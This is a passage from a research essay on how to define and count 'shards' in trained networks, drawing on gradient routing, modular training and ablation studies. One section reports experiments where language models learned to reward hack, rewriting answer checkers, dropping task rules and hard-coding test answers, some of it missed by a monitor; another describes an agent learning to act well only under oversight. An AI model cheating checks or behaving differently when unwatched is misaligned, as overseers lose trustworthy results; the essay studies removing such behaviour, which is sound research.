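Even a complete success of this kind would settle less about shards than about beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues wrote the training statements, so they knew which facts to look for in the weights. Shard researchers have no list of a policy's shards to start from, and a component can influence decisions without representing a statement that could be true or false.

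## Can training be arranged so that the criteria agree?

Shard researchers have no list of a policy's shards, partly because ordinary training lets any reward change almost any weight. A trainer could instead decide in advance which weights each kind of reward may change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general way to do this. Turner was a co-author, but the team wanted to isolate and remove unwanted abilities, not to count shards, so the comparisons below with the three criteria are inferences from their results and those of later teams.

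### Deciding where a reward may write

Gradient routing works like this:

1. Before training, the trainer assigns each kind of example to a region of the network.
2. The network processes each example as usual, with every region contributing.
3. The algorithm works backwards to compute the gradients and multiplies them by a mask. A mask value of 1 lets the gradient through to a region, and 0 blocks it.
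4. The optimiser updates the weights. An example without a label gets a mask of all ones, so it can change every region.
5. After training, the trainer can ablate a region to remove what the network learned there.

If $h$ is a module's output and $m$ is its mask value, the program replaces $h$ with

$$h' = m\,h + (1-m)\,\mathrm{sg}(h)$$

where $\mathrm{sg}(h)$ has the same value as $h$ but lets no gradient through. The value of $h'$ always equals $h$, so the mask affects what the network learns from an example but not how it responds to it.

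Suppose the baby has a juice module and an applause module, whose outputs add up to its score for grasping a pouch. Both outputs start at zero, and the score for not grasping stays at zero. The baby grasps three times, and each time receives a reward of 1. With a baseline of zero and a learning rate of 0.5, the outputs change like this:

| Reward | Mask (juice, applause) | P(grasp) before | Juice module after | Applause module after |
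|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice | 1, 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Applause | 0, 1 | 0.562 | 0.250 | 0.219 |
| Unlabelled | 1, 1 | 0.615 | 0.442 | 0.411 |

If the applause had come first, it would have added 0.25 to the applause module. It added only 0.219 because the juice had already made grasping more likely. The mask stops juice from changing the applause module directly, but juice still affects how much that module learns.

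*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the original method can also change some weights outside the chosen region, because it masks the gradients of a layer's activity. The paper's version avoids this by masking the gradients of the weights themselves.

### Diamonds and ghosts

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on an agent in a 5 by 5 grid. Each episode had a diamond and a ghost on randomly chosen squares, and ended when the agent reached either or after 32 steps. The trainer wanted an agent that went to the diamond, but could only sometimes tell which square the agent had reached. At an oversight level of 10%, for example, each of the two squares independently had a 10% chance of being under oversight. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only when oversight was present.

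The policy had two small networks, or experts, and a gate that decided how much weight to give each. A final layer turned the combined output into action scores. The team compared gradient routing with two baselines, each of which used a single expert and no gate:

| Training | Diamond under oversight | Ghost under oversight | Either without oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | +1, updates the diamond expert | +1, updates the ghost expert | +1, updates both experts |
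| Naive training | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Data filtering | +1 | −1 | Episode discarded |

When the trainer knew which square the agent had reached, an extra term in the loss trained the gate to favour the matching expert. After training, the team set the gate to use only the diamond expert and tested the policy in 512 random grids.

With 5% oversight, Cloud and colleagues' diamond expert performed about as well as the baselines did with six times as much oversight, and it did fairly well even at 1%. Naive training produced an agent that avoided the ghost under oversight but, without oversight, went to the ghost when it was closer than the diamond. Agents trained with data filtering never learned to take the shortest path to the diamond when oversight was below 40%.

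The experiments also included an unrealistic baseline that could identify every square reached but trained on only a fraction of the episodes. At 10% oversight, it took three to four times as many training steps to match gradient routing, but eventually earned a return about 0.2 higher. The diamond expert almost never headed for the ghost alone, but it would walk into the ghost if the ghost lay on the shortest path to the diamond. Judged by outcome, its causal role was to reach the diamond, not to avoid the ghost. Both squares were worth 1, so the rewards gave it no reason to avoid the ghost.

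Despite the experts' names, their reward histories were not cleanly separated. At 10% oversight, roughly nine in ten of the squares reached would have had no label, so some ghost rewards probably changed the diamond expert. Both kinds of reward also trained the shared final layer.

The gate can limit this mixing. If it gives the diamond expert a weight of 0.9 and the ghost expert 0.1, the diamond expert's output receives nine times as much gradient, even without a label. The trigger therefore helps determine the reward history. When the team fixed the gate to mix the experts equally, routing produced some specialisation early on, but on average it faded. A trainable gate without routing didn't reliably produce specialised experts either.

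### A known history with an unexpected trigger

The invented policy at the fork shows that routing doesn't guarantee that the criteria agree. Its trainer used a simple form of routing, in which rewards for food and for the exit changed separate components, yet the three groupings disagreed as much as they could.

Cloud and colleagues found a real example of a trigger that was broader than the history. They trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the pictures from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the top 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the bottom 16. To see what the bottom half had learned, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild all ten digits from it alone. The table shows the average error per pixel:

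| How the compressing network trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing, no penalties, a main decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Only 5–9, no routing or penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The penalties discouraged large values and correlations between the halves. Routing produced the intended split only when combined with these penalties. In the last row, the network was trained without any digits from 0 to 4, but its code still held enough information to rebuild them. Presumably the network had learned strokes and curves that all digits share. The experiment did not use reinforcement learning, but a reward could equally produce a detector that also responds to things the reward never involved.

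### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues noticed that when they routed a few labelled examples to one part of a model, what the model learned from related, unlabelled examples often ended up there too. They call this absorption. In one test, they trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal state. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", and changing the number made the model write about California and other states.

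Their explanation is that routing builds a useful feature in the chosen region, and that this feature is also active on related examples and helps the network predict them. The network then makes smaller errors on those examples, so training does less to build the same feature elsewhere.

The earlier calculation about duplicate grabbing circuits suggests another reason. In that calculation, a reward strengthened an established circuit a hundred times as much as a weak potential one. If the established circuit is in the chosen region and the weak one is elsewhere, about 99% of the total strengthening from an unlabelled reward happens in the chosen region, even though the mask lets the gradient reach both regions.

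Shilov and colleagues measured how completely absorption works. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer for Spanish. In one run they left the labels off 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words). After they removed the parts reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

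Unlabelled Spanish text also produced much larger relative gradients in the Spanish parts than in the rest of the network, as absorption predicts. But English and Spanish text produced gradients of similar size in the rest, so gradient size can't fully explain the low leakage.

Absorption means that the trainer's labels are not a complete history. The gradient from "Oregon" had no mask, so it could update the California number. Those updates might have given the number its broader role, or the network might have generalised what it learned from "California". The history criterion can still account for the extra updates, but only if someone records which examples changed the region, including those the trainer didn't assign to it.

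### Cheats that the monitor missed

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models that learn to cheat. In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had to reach a target number using arithmetic, and could also edit the program that checked its answer. A monitor detected when the model replaced this program with one that always passes, but missed other kinds of cheating, such as removing the rule that each number can be used only once.

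The team added two sets of neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to remove later. Flagged answers could update only the removable set, with their gradient doubled, while other answers could update both. Flagging didn't change an answer's reward. At the same time, the team trained the model on ordinary programming problems with the removable set switched off.

With both sets active, the model used the flagged cheat in up to 38% of its answers. Removing the second set reduced total cheating to 1.6%, below the 4.7% rate before reinforcement learning. Without routing, removing the same set left cheating at about 22%. Penalising flagged answers stopped the flagged cheat, but the model then removed the number rule in about 26% of its answers.

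The removable set also affected tasks outside its training. On a different set of programming problems, the full model cheated 39.6% of the time, compared with 11.5% before reinforcement learning and 9.9% after the set was removed. The full model mostly cheated by writing the visible test's expected answers into its code, which had been impossible in the arithmetic game. Models trained on the game without routing also cheated more on these problems, so routing didn't cause the spread, but it put the cause where the team could remove it.

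The trigger extended beyond the training task but did not cover every opportunity to cheat. In four of the five other prompt formats the team tried, the full model cheated at about its original rate. The set's causal role had changed if roles are defined by particular actions, because it now promoted a cheat that no reward in the game had reinforced. Defined by outcomes, its role was still to pass tests without solving the problem.

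Ward and colleagues aren't sure that absorption explains their results. In the arithmetic game, the model may have rarely tried unflagged cheats because the flagged one already earned the reward. The removable set may instead have made all cheating more likely, so that unflagged cheats caused smaller updates. Inoculation prompts may work in a similar way. In exploratory tests, Ward and colleagues didn't find the strong separation in gradient sizes that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

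The choice of labels can also determine whether routing works. In a small arithmetic task, a 135-million-parameter model earned extra reward for adding words such as "indeed" and "actually" to its answers. Routing worked when the monitor flagged "indeed" and missed the others. Swapping the flagged and unflagged words left the available rewards unchanged, but the model still cheated about 60% of the time after the removal.

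The team's largest test used supervised fine-tuning on a 32-billion-parameter model. Half of the training examples involved cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When told to cheat, the model cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained only on honest examples. However, each method had only one training run, and the advantage was less clear when the models weren't told to cheat.

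### Modules and gates

A more direct way to control a trigger is to build it into the architecture. DEMix layers give each subject its own expert and use only that expert on text labelled with the subject. If the labels are right, each expert is active on the same kind of text it was trained on, so its history and trigger match.

But training each expert on separate examples also prevents absorption, in which a feature learned by one expert makes it unnecessary for the other to learn it. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, with a separate expert for stories about trees and forests. If any of those stories lacked a label, the other expert learned from the unlabelled ones, so removing the forest expert didn't remove the model's ability to predict forest stories.

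Later designs combine routing with switchable modules. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), hazardous text can change only certain experts and the routers that choose between experts, and the model cannot use those experts on general text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave models separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Switching these modules on or off let one 800-million-parameter model approximate five models trained on differently filtered data.

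Roland and colleagues tested their method on models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With all the modules active on unlabelled text, the method isolated the sensitive knowledge better than data filtering did when half the labels were missing. But after training, a person decides which modules to switch on, so that part of the trigger is outside the network. The modules also hold knowledge, which could serve many motives.

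A gate doesn't determine causal role either. At the fork, a gate that opened one module for the light and another for the tone would put $u_1$ and $u_4$ in the same module, although they push in opposite directions. The trainer would also have to control what each module does when active, and test its effect by ablation.

Forcing computations into separate parts of a model can require more computing or make the model worse. Shilov and colleagues estimate that removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia took about 5% to 6% more computing for the same general performance. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports worse results from a stricter separation, in which repeated text and other text updated entirely different neurons. The model was worse than an ordinary one even before any neurons were removed, and removing those for repeated text did more damage as training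 went on, apparently because some neurons need to learn from all the text.

Giving each shard its own parameters is difficult when shards share capabilities. An agent can use the same path-finding to reach a diamond or a ghost. Cloud and colleagues distinguish such capabilities from dispositions, which determine what the agent does with them, and suspect that dispositions are easier to separate. A trainer could leave the path-finding shared and route only the choice of destination to separate parameters. The choices would then have separate histories, but both rewards would still have shaped the path-finding, so by the history criterion it would belong to both shards or to neither.

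## Which criterion should win when they disagree?

Gradient routing gives a trainer some control over what builds a circuit, but the circuit's trigger and causal role can still fail to match that history. Counting the network's shards then requires choosing a criterion. Shard theorists don't seem to have argued this out in print. Except where a view or experiment is credited to someone, the arguments below are reconstructions of what each side could say, and the verdicts on them are inferences.

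### The case for history

Pope and Turner describe a "family shard" as an abstraction over varied subshards that similar reward events have strengthened. They don't think most of these subshards steer towards the same kind of future. For example, one might make a woman ring her mother on Sundays, another might make her defend her brother in arguments, and a third might keep her at the dinner table after the meal. The trigger and causal-role criteria would split these into several shards, because no single scene activates all three and they don't produce a common outcome. Only reward history groups them together, since time with her family rewarded them all.

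CHAI gives a similar example. A friend's smile sets off a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. Those thoughts come at different moments and lead to different actions, but the same smile rewards both.

A developer also knows the rewards before training ends, but has to discover triggers and causal roles afterwards. Turner has said he used shard theory to predict that the maze agent would sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes go to the top-right corner. Reward history can also explain why a shard has a particular trigger. Psychologists have got people to obey cruel orders by having an authoritative man in a lab coat give them, and nobody would expect a chihuahua to work as well. A shard theorist can explain the difference by pointing out that people were rewarded in the past for deferring to authority figures,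 not to small dogs.

Udell's *Shard Theory* describes the programme's aim as explaining how the rewards an agent receives relate to the values it learns. That aim is a reason not to define shards by their rewards. If "food shard" means whatever food rewards built, then food rewards build food shards by definition. The interesting claim is that food rewards tend to build circuits that seek food. To test it, we need to recognise food-seeking circuits without looking up what built them. The forum wiki's *Shard Theory* entry comes closer to this when it describes a shard gaining reinforcement, since that treats the shard as something we could identify before the reward arrived.

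The label "family shard" is convenient for talking about the woman's life, but it doesn't identify a part of her that does one job. Removing everything that family time had strengthened would stop the Sunday calls, but might also make her forget the way to her mother's house.

### The same weights by another route

A more serious objection is that history adds nothing once we know the network's present state. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights at step $t$ and $m_t$ whatever the optimiser has stored, such as Adam's running averages. The action probabilities depend on $\theta_t$, and a training step on a new batch of episodes $D_t$ has the form

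$$(\theta_{t+1}, m_{t+1}) = U(\theta_t, m_t, D_t)$$

Earlier rewards don't appear on the right-hand side. They affect the step only through $\theta_t$ and $m_t$. Two policies with the same weights and stored values therefore behave identically, and will stay identical as long as they train on the same batches with the same random choices.

The present state has to include everything the program uses, such as the learning rate, any critic, and any memory the agent carries forward. Some programs also keep old episodes and train on them again. These episodes record history, but they affect the next step only because the program still has them.

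The history criterion can assign different shards, or none, to policies that no ablation or further training could distinguish. The trainer of the policy at the fork used food to build $u_1$ and $u_2$. Suppose a second trainer always puts food on the left, lets reward change only $u_1$ and $u_3$, and freezes them when they reach 2 and 1. She then always puts the exit on the right, lets reward change only $u_2$ and $u_4$, and freezes each at 1. Her policy has the same strengths as the first, but the history criterion groups $u_1$ with $u_3$. If a third trainer types in the same four numbers by hand, his policy has no shards under Pope and Turner's definition, because no reward events produced it.

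This is the Swampman problem, but it is less far-fetched for networks, because people routinely copy, merge and edit weights. An exact copy of a file presumably inherits the original's history. If someone trains a second network to imitate the first, or adjusts a few weights by hand, it is less clear which rewards shaped the result, though predicting what the new network will do doesn't require settling this.

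A defender of the history criterion could reply that "shard" is a theoretical term that theorists may define as they like, much as Millikan did with "function". But then we can't predict anything about a policy from the number of shards alone. Any prediction has to rest on Pope and Turner's further conjecture that circuits fire and steer much as they did when reward strengthened them. Where that conjecture fails, a name based on history will mislead anyone who uses it to predict behaviour.

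### History as evidence

The redundancy argument assumes that someone can work out what the weights do, which is hard for a large network. A training log can be quite easy to read, and the reward history then provides evidence about the weights with little effort.

Suppose an analyst wants to know which of 1,000 pairs of components share parameters, so that training one component also changes the other. Suppose 100 pairs do, and the same kind of reward built both components in 60 of those pairs and in 180 of the other 900. If she checks only the 240 pairs with a common history, she will find 60% of the pairs that share parameters by checking 24% of the total. But once she has calculated how a training step would affect a particular pair, that pair's history adds nothing to her prediction.

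This evidence is better for some networks than for others. It would have been a poor guide to the inoculated models that learned Hitler's biography, because models with the same history responded very differently to the training instruction.

Reward history also matters for questions about networks that haven't been trained yet. A developer who wants her next model not to cheat needs to know what would happen if she dropped one reward or changed a prompt. She can't learn that from the finished model's weights alone, because they are the result of only one training run. She therefore has a good reason to keep training records, but she still has to describe the behaviour she wants to prevent by when it occurs and what it does.

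### The case for trigger

Trigger sets are useful for monitoring a model in use because they show which components are likely to be active in a given situation, and finding them requires neither training records nor ablation. Defining shards by their triggers also fits shard theory, since every exposition of it calls shards "contextually activated". If a model cheats only when a prompt resembles its training prompts, a monitor should look for that resemblance, whatever reward produced the cheating.

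The usual complaint is that the groups change with the sample of observations, as they did for the maze network. A defender can reply that the sample should consist of the situations the agent will actually meet, and that anyone using a different sample is addressing a different question. This reply seems fair, but it makes the number of shards depend on the agent's surroundings as well as on the agent, so a robot could gain a shard by moving to another building.

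Grouping opposed influences is harder to defend. At the fork, $u_1$ and $u_4$ respond to the same light and push in opposite directions, so someone who knows only that the light shard is active can't tell which way the agent is likely to go. The criterion also fits badly with the idea of bidding. If the baby only ever saw the juice and the adult together, the circuits for approaching each would form one shard, and there would no longer be two shards to bid against each other.

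### The case for causal role

Changing an agent's behaviour requires finding the components that cause it. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) give a good example, from image recognition rather than reinforcement learning, in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They trained a network on pictures in which half of the aeroplanes had a blue square added. Adding the square to test pictures then reduced the network's accuracy from 89% to 37%.

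The team compared each component's influence on ten pictures with the square and the same ten without it. Ablating the 25 components this comparison identified raised accuracy on pictures with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most one percentage point. The researchers had planted the fault themselves, but they didn't need training records to find the components, because they used the components' effects and the contexts in which those effects appeared.

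Measuring an effect is harder than this success suggests. *FlyHack* (2026) searched ten models of fly vision for connections that were enough to reproduce each model's judgement of the direction of movement, building up a set of connections as it went. When all other connections were set to zero, the search found no sufficient set of 60 or fewer in any model. When the others kept their average values for the same moving image, it succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of those 16 sets contained any path from the light receptors to the part that read out the direction. The averages had leaked information about the image, so the search had usually not found a small circuit.

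Setting a component to zero can distort the result in the other direction. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues that much of the damage that earlier methods measured comes from giving the rest of the network misleading information through the replacement value, not from losing the component's contribution. It proposes replacing the component's output with the constant that best fits the information from the other components.

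The choice of components can also affect the number of shards an analyst counts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a complete list of indivisible features inside a language model. They found that smaller autoencoders miss features, and that latents in a larger autoencoder often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. If an analyst gets 40 shards from one autoencoder and 70 from another, the difference may be due only to the autoencoders' sizes.

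Given these problems, a claim about causal role should state which components, inputs and replacement values it is based on. The problems aren't a reason to prefer reward history, because that criterion also depends on choices about which rewards are similar and which components to start measuring from.

### Does a full causal role include the trigger?

The causal-role criterion compares what components do when they are active and ignores when that is. A fuller description would give each component's effect on every observation. For the components at the fork, this can be a pair of numbers, the push towards the left in the light and in the tone:

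$$u_1 = (2, 0), \quad u_2 = (0, -1), \quad u_3 = (0, 1), \quad u_4 = (-1, 0)$$

The zeros in this list show where a component makes no difference, so the list also gives the triggers. In more complicated policies, a component can be active without affecting the decision because another component is enough to produce it, so the full description must include what happens when other components are missing. A component that makes no difference even then isn't influencing decisions, and shard theory gives no reason to count it as a shard.

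So a full causal role includes the part of the trigger that matters for decisions. That leaves two criteria, one about how a component came about and the other about what it does now and in which situations.

But this doesn't produce a better partition. At the fork, $u_1$ and $u_4$ now have opposite roles, as do $u_2$ and $u_3$, and every other pair has a cosine similarity of zero. If components must have similar full roles to share a shard, the policy has four shards with one component each. To get larger groups, we have to ignore some differences. The trigger criterion ignores the direction of the push, and the causal-role criterion ignores where the push occurs.

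A component's full causal role also leaves out how it will respond to further training. Giving $u_1$ and $u_2$ a shared gain changed none of their effects on present decisions, but it did change the result of the next punishment. A complete account of the present policy would also have to include the shared parameters.

### Choosing a criterion by purpose

When the criteria disagree, researchers could choose the one that suits their purpose. Leask and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers who can't find a canonical set of units could choose the autoencoder size that suits their task. A team that wants to stop a behaviour could group components by what they promote, while a team that wants to know when to watch for it could group them by trigger. Benzer defined separate units for function, mutation and recombination, which shows that a science can use several kinds of unit as long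 as people say which one they mean.

This would prevent most misunderstandings about "the cheese shard", but it could make any grouping look acceptable. A team could choose causal role because it wanted to change behaviour, group components by their effects in ten mazes, and find that the groups were useless in the eleventh. The team's purpose may determine which kind of similarity to look for, but the team still has to check whether the groups serve that purpose.

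### Scoring a partition by its predictions

One way to check a partition is to test whether the members of each group resemble one another. If they do, an experimenter should be able to predict the result for an untested component from the results for the rest of its group. She can compare the partitions' prediction errors with each other and with the error from guessing that the untested component has no effect.

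This would extend work that has already had some success. Shah and colleagues ablated random sets of the 2,306 components in an image network, and fitted a score to each component so that adding up the scores would predict the result. On sets they hadn't used for fitting, the average correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.74 when they ablated 10% of the components and 0.68 when they ablated 15%. In a network ten times as large, it was 0.65. The best rival method, which ablated each component alone, reached 0.34. The researchers scored individual components and didn't test groups or predict the effects of further training.

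The policy at the fork is small enough to try both. The first column of scores below uses the effect of ablating each component in the context where it is active. The others use the amount by which its strength changes, ignoring direction, when the trainer punishes a right turn in the light. In each case the partner's result serves as the prediction, and the table gives the average error:

| Partition | Effect of ablation | Change after punishment, separate strengths | Change after punishment, $u_1$ and $u_2$ share a gain |
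|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2.5 | 0.073 | 0.110 |
| Trigger | 2.5 | 0 | 0.183 |
| Causal role | 0.5 | 0.073 | 0.183 |
| No groups, always predict zero | 1.25 | 0.037 | 0.128 |

Each criterion does best in one column, where the other two do worse than a prediction of no change. Causal role predicts the effects of ablations because components that push the same way have similar effects. Trigger predicts the size of the changes when all the strengths are separate, because the punishment affects only the components that respond to the light.

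Grouping by history has the lower error in the last column only because of which components share the gain. If $u_1$ had shared it with $u_3$, the errors would have been 0.110 for causal role and 0.183 for history. Grouping components by shared parameters would give the lower error in both cases, without using their reward history.

If the prediction also has to include the direction of the change, trigger loses its advantage in the second column and all three partitions have an error of 0.073. But we can use the shared trigger to predict that $u_1$ and $u_4$ will change by the same amount, and their pushes to predict that $u_1$ will rise and $u_4$ will fall. That is a reason to include both trigger and push when describing a component, even if one of them is enough for a particular partition.

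A score of this kind can't determine which criterion to use without a purpose, because someone has to decide which results to predict. But it could show that a partition doesn't serve its intended purpose. For a fair comparison, the tests should come from situations that weren't used to form the groups, and the scores would need some correction when partitions have very different numbers of groups.

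The tests should also include joint ablations, because ablating one component at a time can miss redundant components, such as the pairs built into the artificial network in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026).

Adding up the effects of single ablations can also overestimate the effect of removing a group of related features. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) cites experiments on a model of gene activity in cells, where researchers ablated 20 pairs of features, each pair from the same biological pathway. The joint effects were smaller than the sums of the separate effects, with a median ratio of 0.74.

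### Doing without a count

A more radical response is to stop counting shards and leave the policy's components ungrouped. An analyst could describe each component by its effects, the situations in which they occur and the parameters it shares with others. Any partition discards some of this information, and the number of shards would add nothing to the full description.

One of shard theory's developers has described a similar picture, in which a network contains a continuous spread of possible agents, each with its own values, and shards are the dense regions. The developer gives the example of a three-layer network in which we call each layer an agent. We could instead divide the network into any other parts that together included all the weights, and training would go exactly as before. In an extreme case, each layer might handle one rewarded task and receive updates only for that task,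 which would make the layers natural units, but the developer expects real specialisation to be much less strict.

A graded description also makes it easier to accept that a circuit can belong partly to two shards. For example, it can record that the maze agent's direction channels help with both destinations, without assigning them to just one shard. If the network were one tightly coupled circuit, a graded description would show that too, but a method that must return groups would still divide the network into groups.

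But people can't do much with the full description. Shah and colleagues' largest network has 82,944 components, which make about 3.4 billion pairs. A safety team has to decide what to monitor or remove, which usually means naming a group. Refusing to name any groups would also hide real divisions. If two sets of components had strong similarities within each set and almost none between them, and this held across different samples and replacement values, it would be unreasonable not to count them as two groups.

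Counting shards is much like counting mountains. Surveyors can disagree about whether a ridge has one summit or three, depending on how deep a dip has to be to separate them, but the mountains are still real, and two peaks on opposite sides of a valley are still separate. A count of shards is trustworthy if it stays the same under reasonable changes in how we measure. Otherwise, it is better to report the influences and how much they overlap.

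### The verdict applied to three cases

The argument from present weights shows that reward history should not define a shard, though history can still serve as evidence and as a guide to future training runs. The trigger criterion describes something important but leaves out what the components do. Causal role is therefore the best default for naming a shard, provided the description includes where the influence occurs. Researchers can then choose which differences to ignore based on their purpose, and check whether the grouping was worthwhile by using it to predict the results of new tests. None of the researchers cited here has defended this combination, which is an inference from the arguments above, as is its application to the cases below.

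In CoinRun, every reward came from a coin, but the trained agent usually ran past the coin when the researchers moved it. If we name shards by their reward history, whatever made the agent run right is part of a coin shard, and we would expect it to help the agent find the coin. "A tendency to run to the right-hand end" predicts much more of what the agent did, both in training and afterwards. It also lets us treat the new levels as further situations where the same influence acts, without adding a second shard. However, it only describes behaviour, which more than one circuit could produce. The history is still useful for choosing a remedy, because it shows that the agent had rarely if ever needed to tell the coin from the end of the level.

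The proposed verdict for the maze agent is that it has at least two shards, one that draws it to the cheese and one that draws it to the corner. They count as two even though they share a reward history and the cheese and the corner are both in view in an ordinary maze. Separating them helps predict what happens when an experimenter moves the cheese or weakens one of the pulls. It doesn't settle whether the 11 cheese-tracking channels are one shard or several, but the exact number isn't worth defending, because the useful grouping depends on the purpose. The 11 channels are a sensible, though incomplete, group for someone who wants to stop the agent pursuing cheese, but the group is too coarse for someone who wants to know what channel 42 does in one part of the maze.

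The baby that was rewarded with both juice and applause for grabbing pouches is a harder case, because it might have one circuit or two. If applause only strengthened the circuit that juice had built, there is one shard, despite the two kinds of reward. Suppose instead that there are two circuits, one for pouches with the label showing and one for pouches with the label hidden. A parent who wants to stop all the grabbing can treat them as one shard, but will have to deal with both circuits. A parent who wants to discourage grabbing only when the label is hidden should treat them as two, and should find out whether they share parameters before punishing the baby for either kind of grab. The different rewards are a reason to suspect two circuits. But if the circuits respond to the same pouches, push the arm in the same way and change together under further training, neither parent has a reason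 to count them separately just because they began with different rewards.
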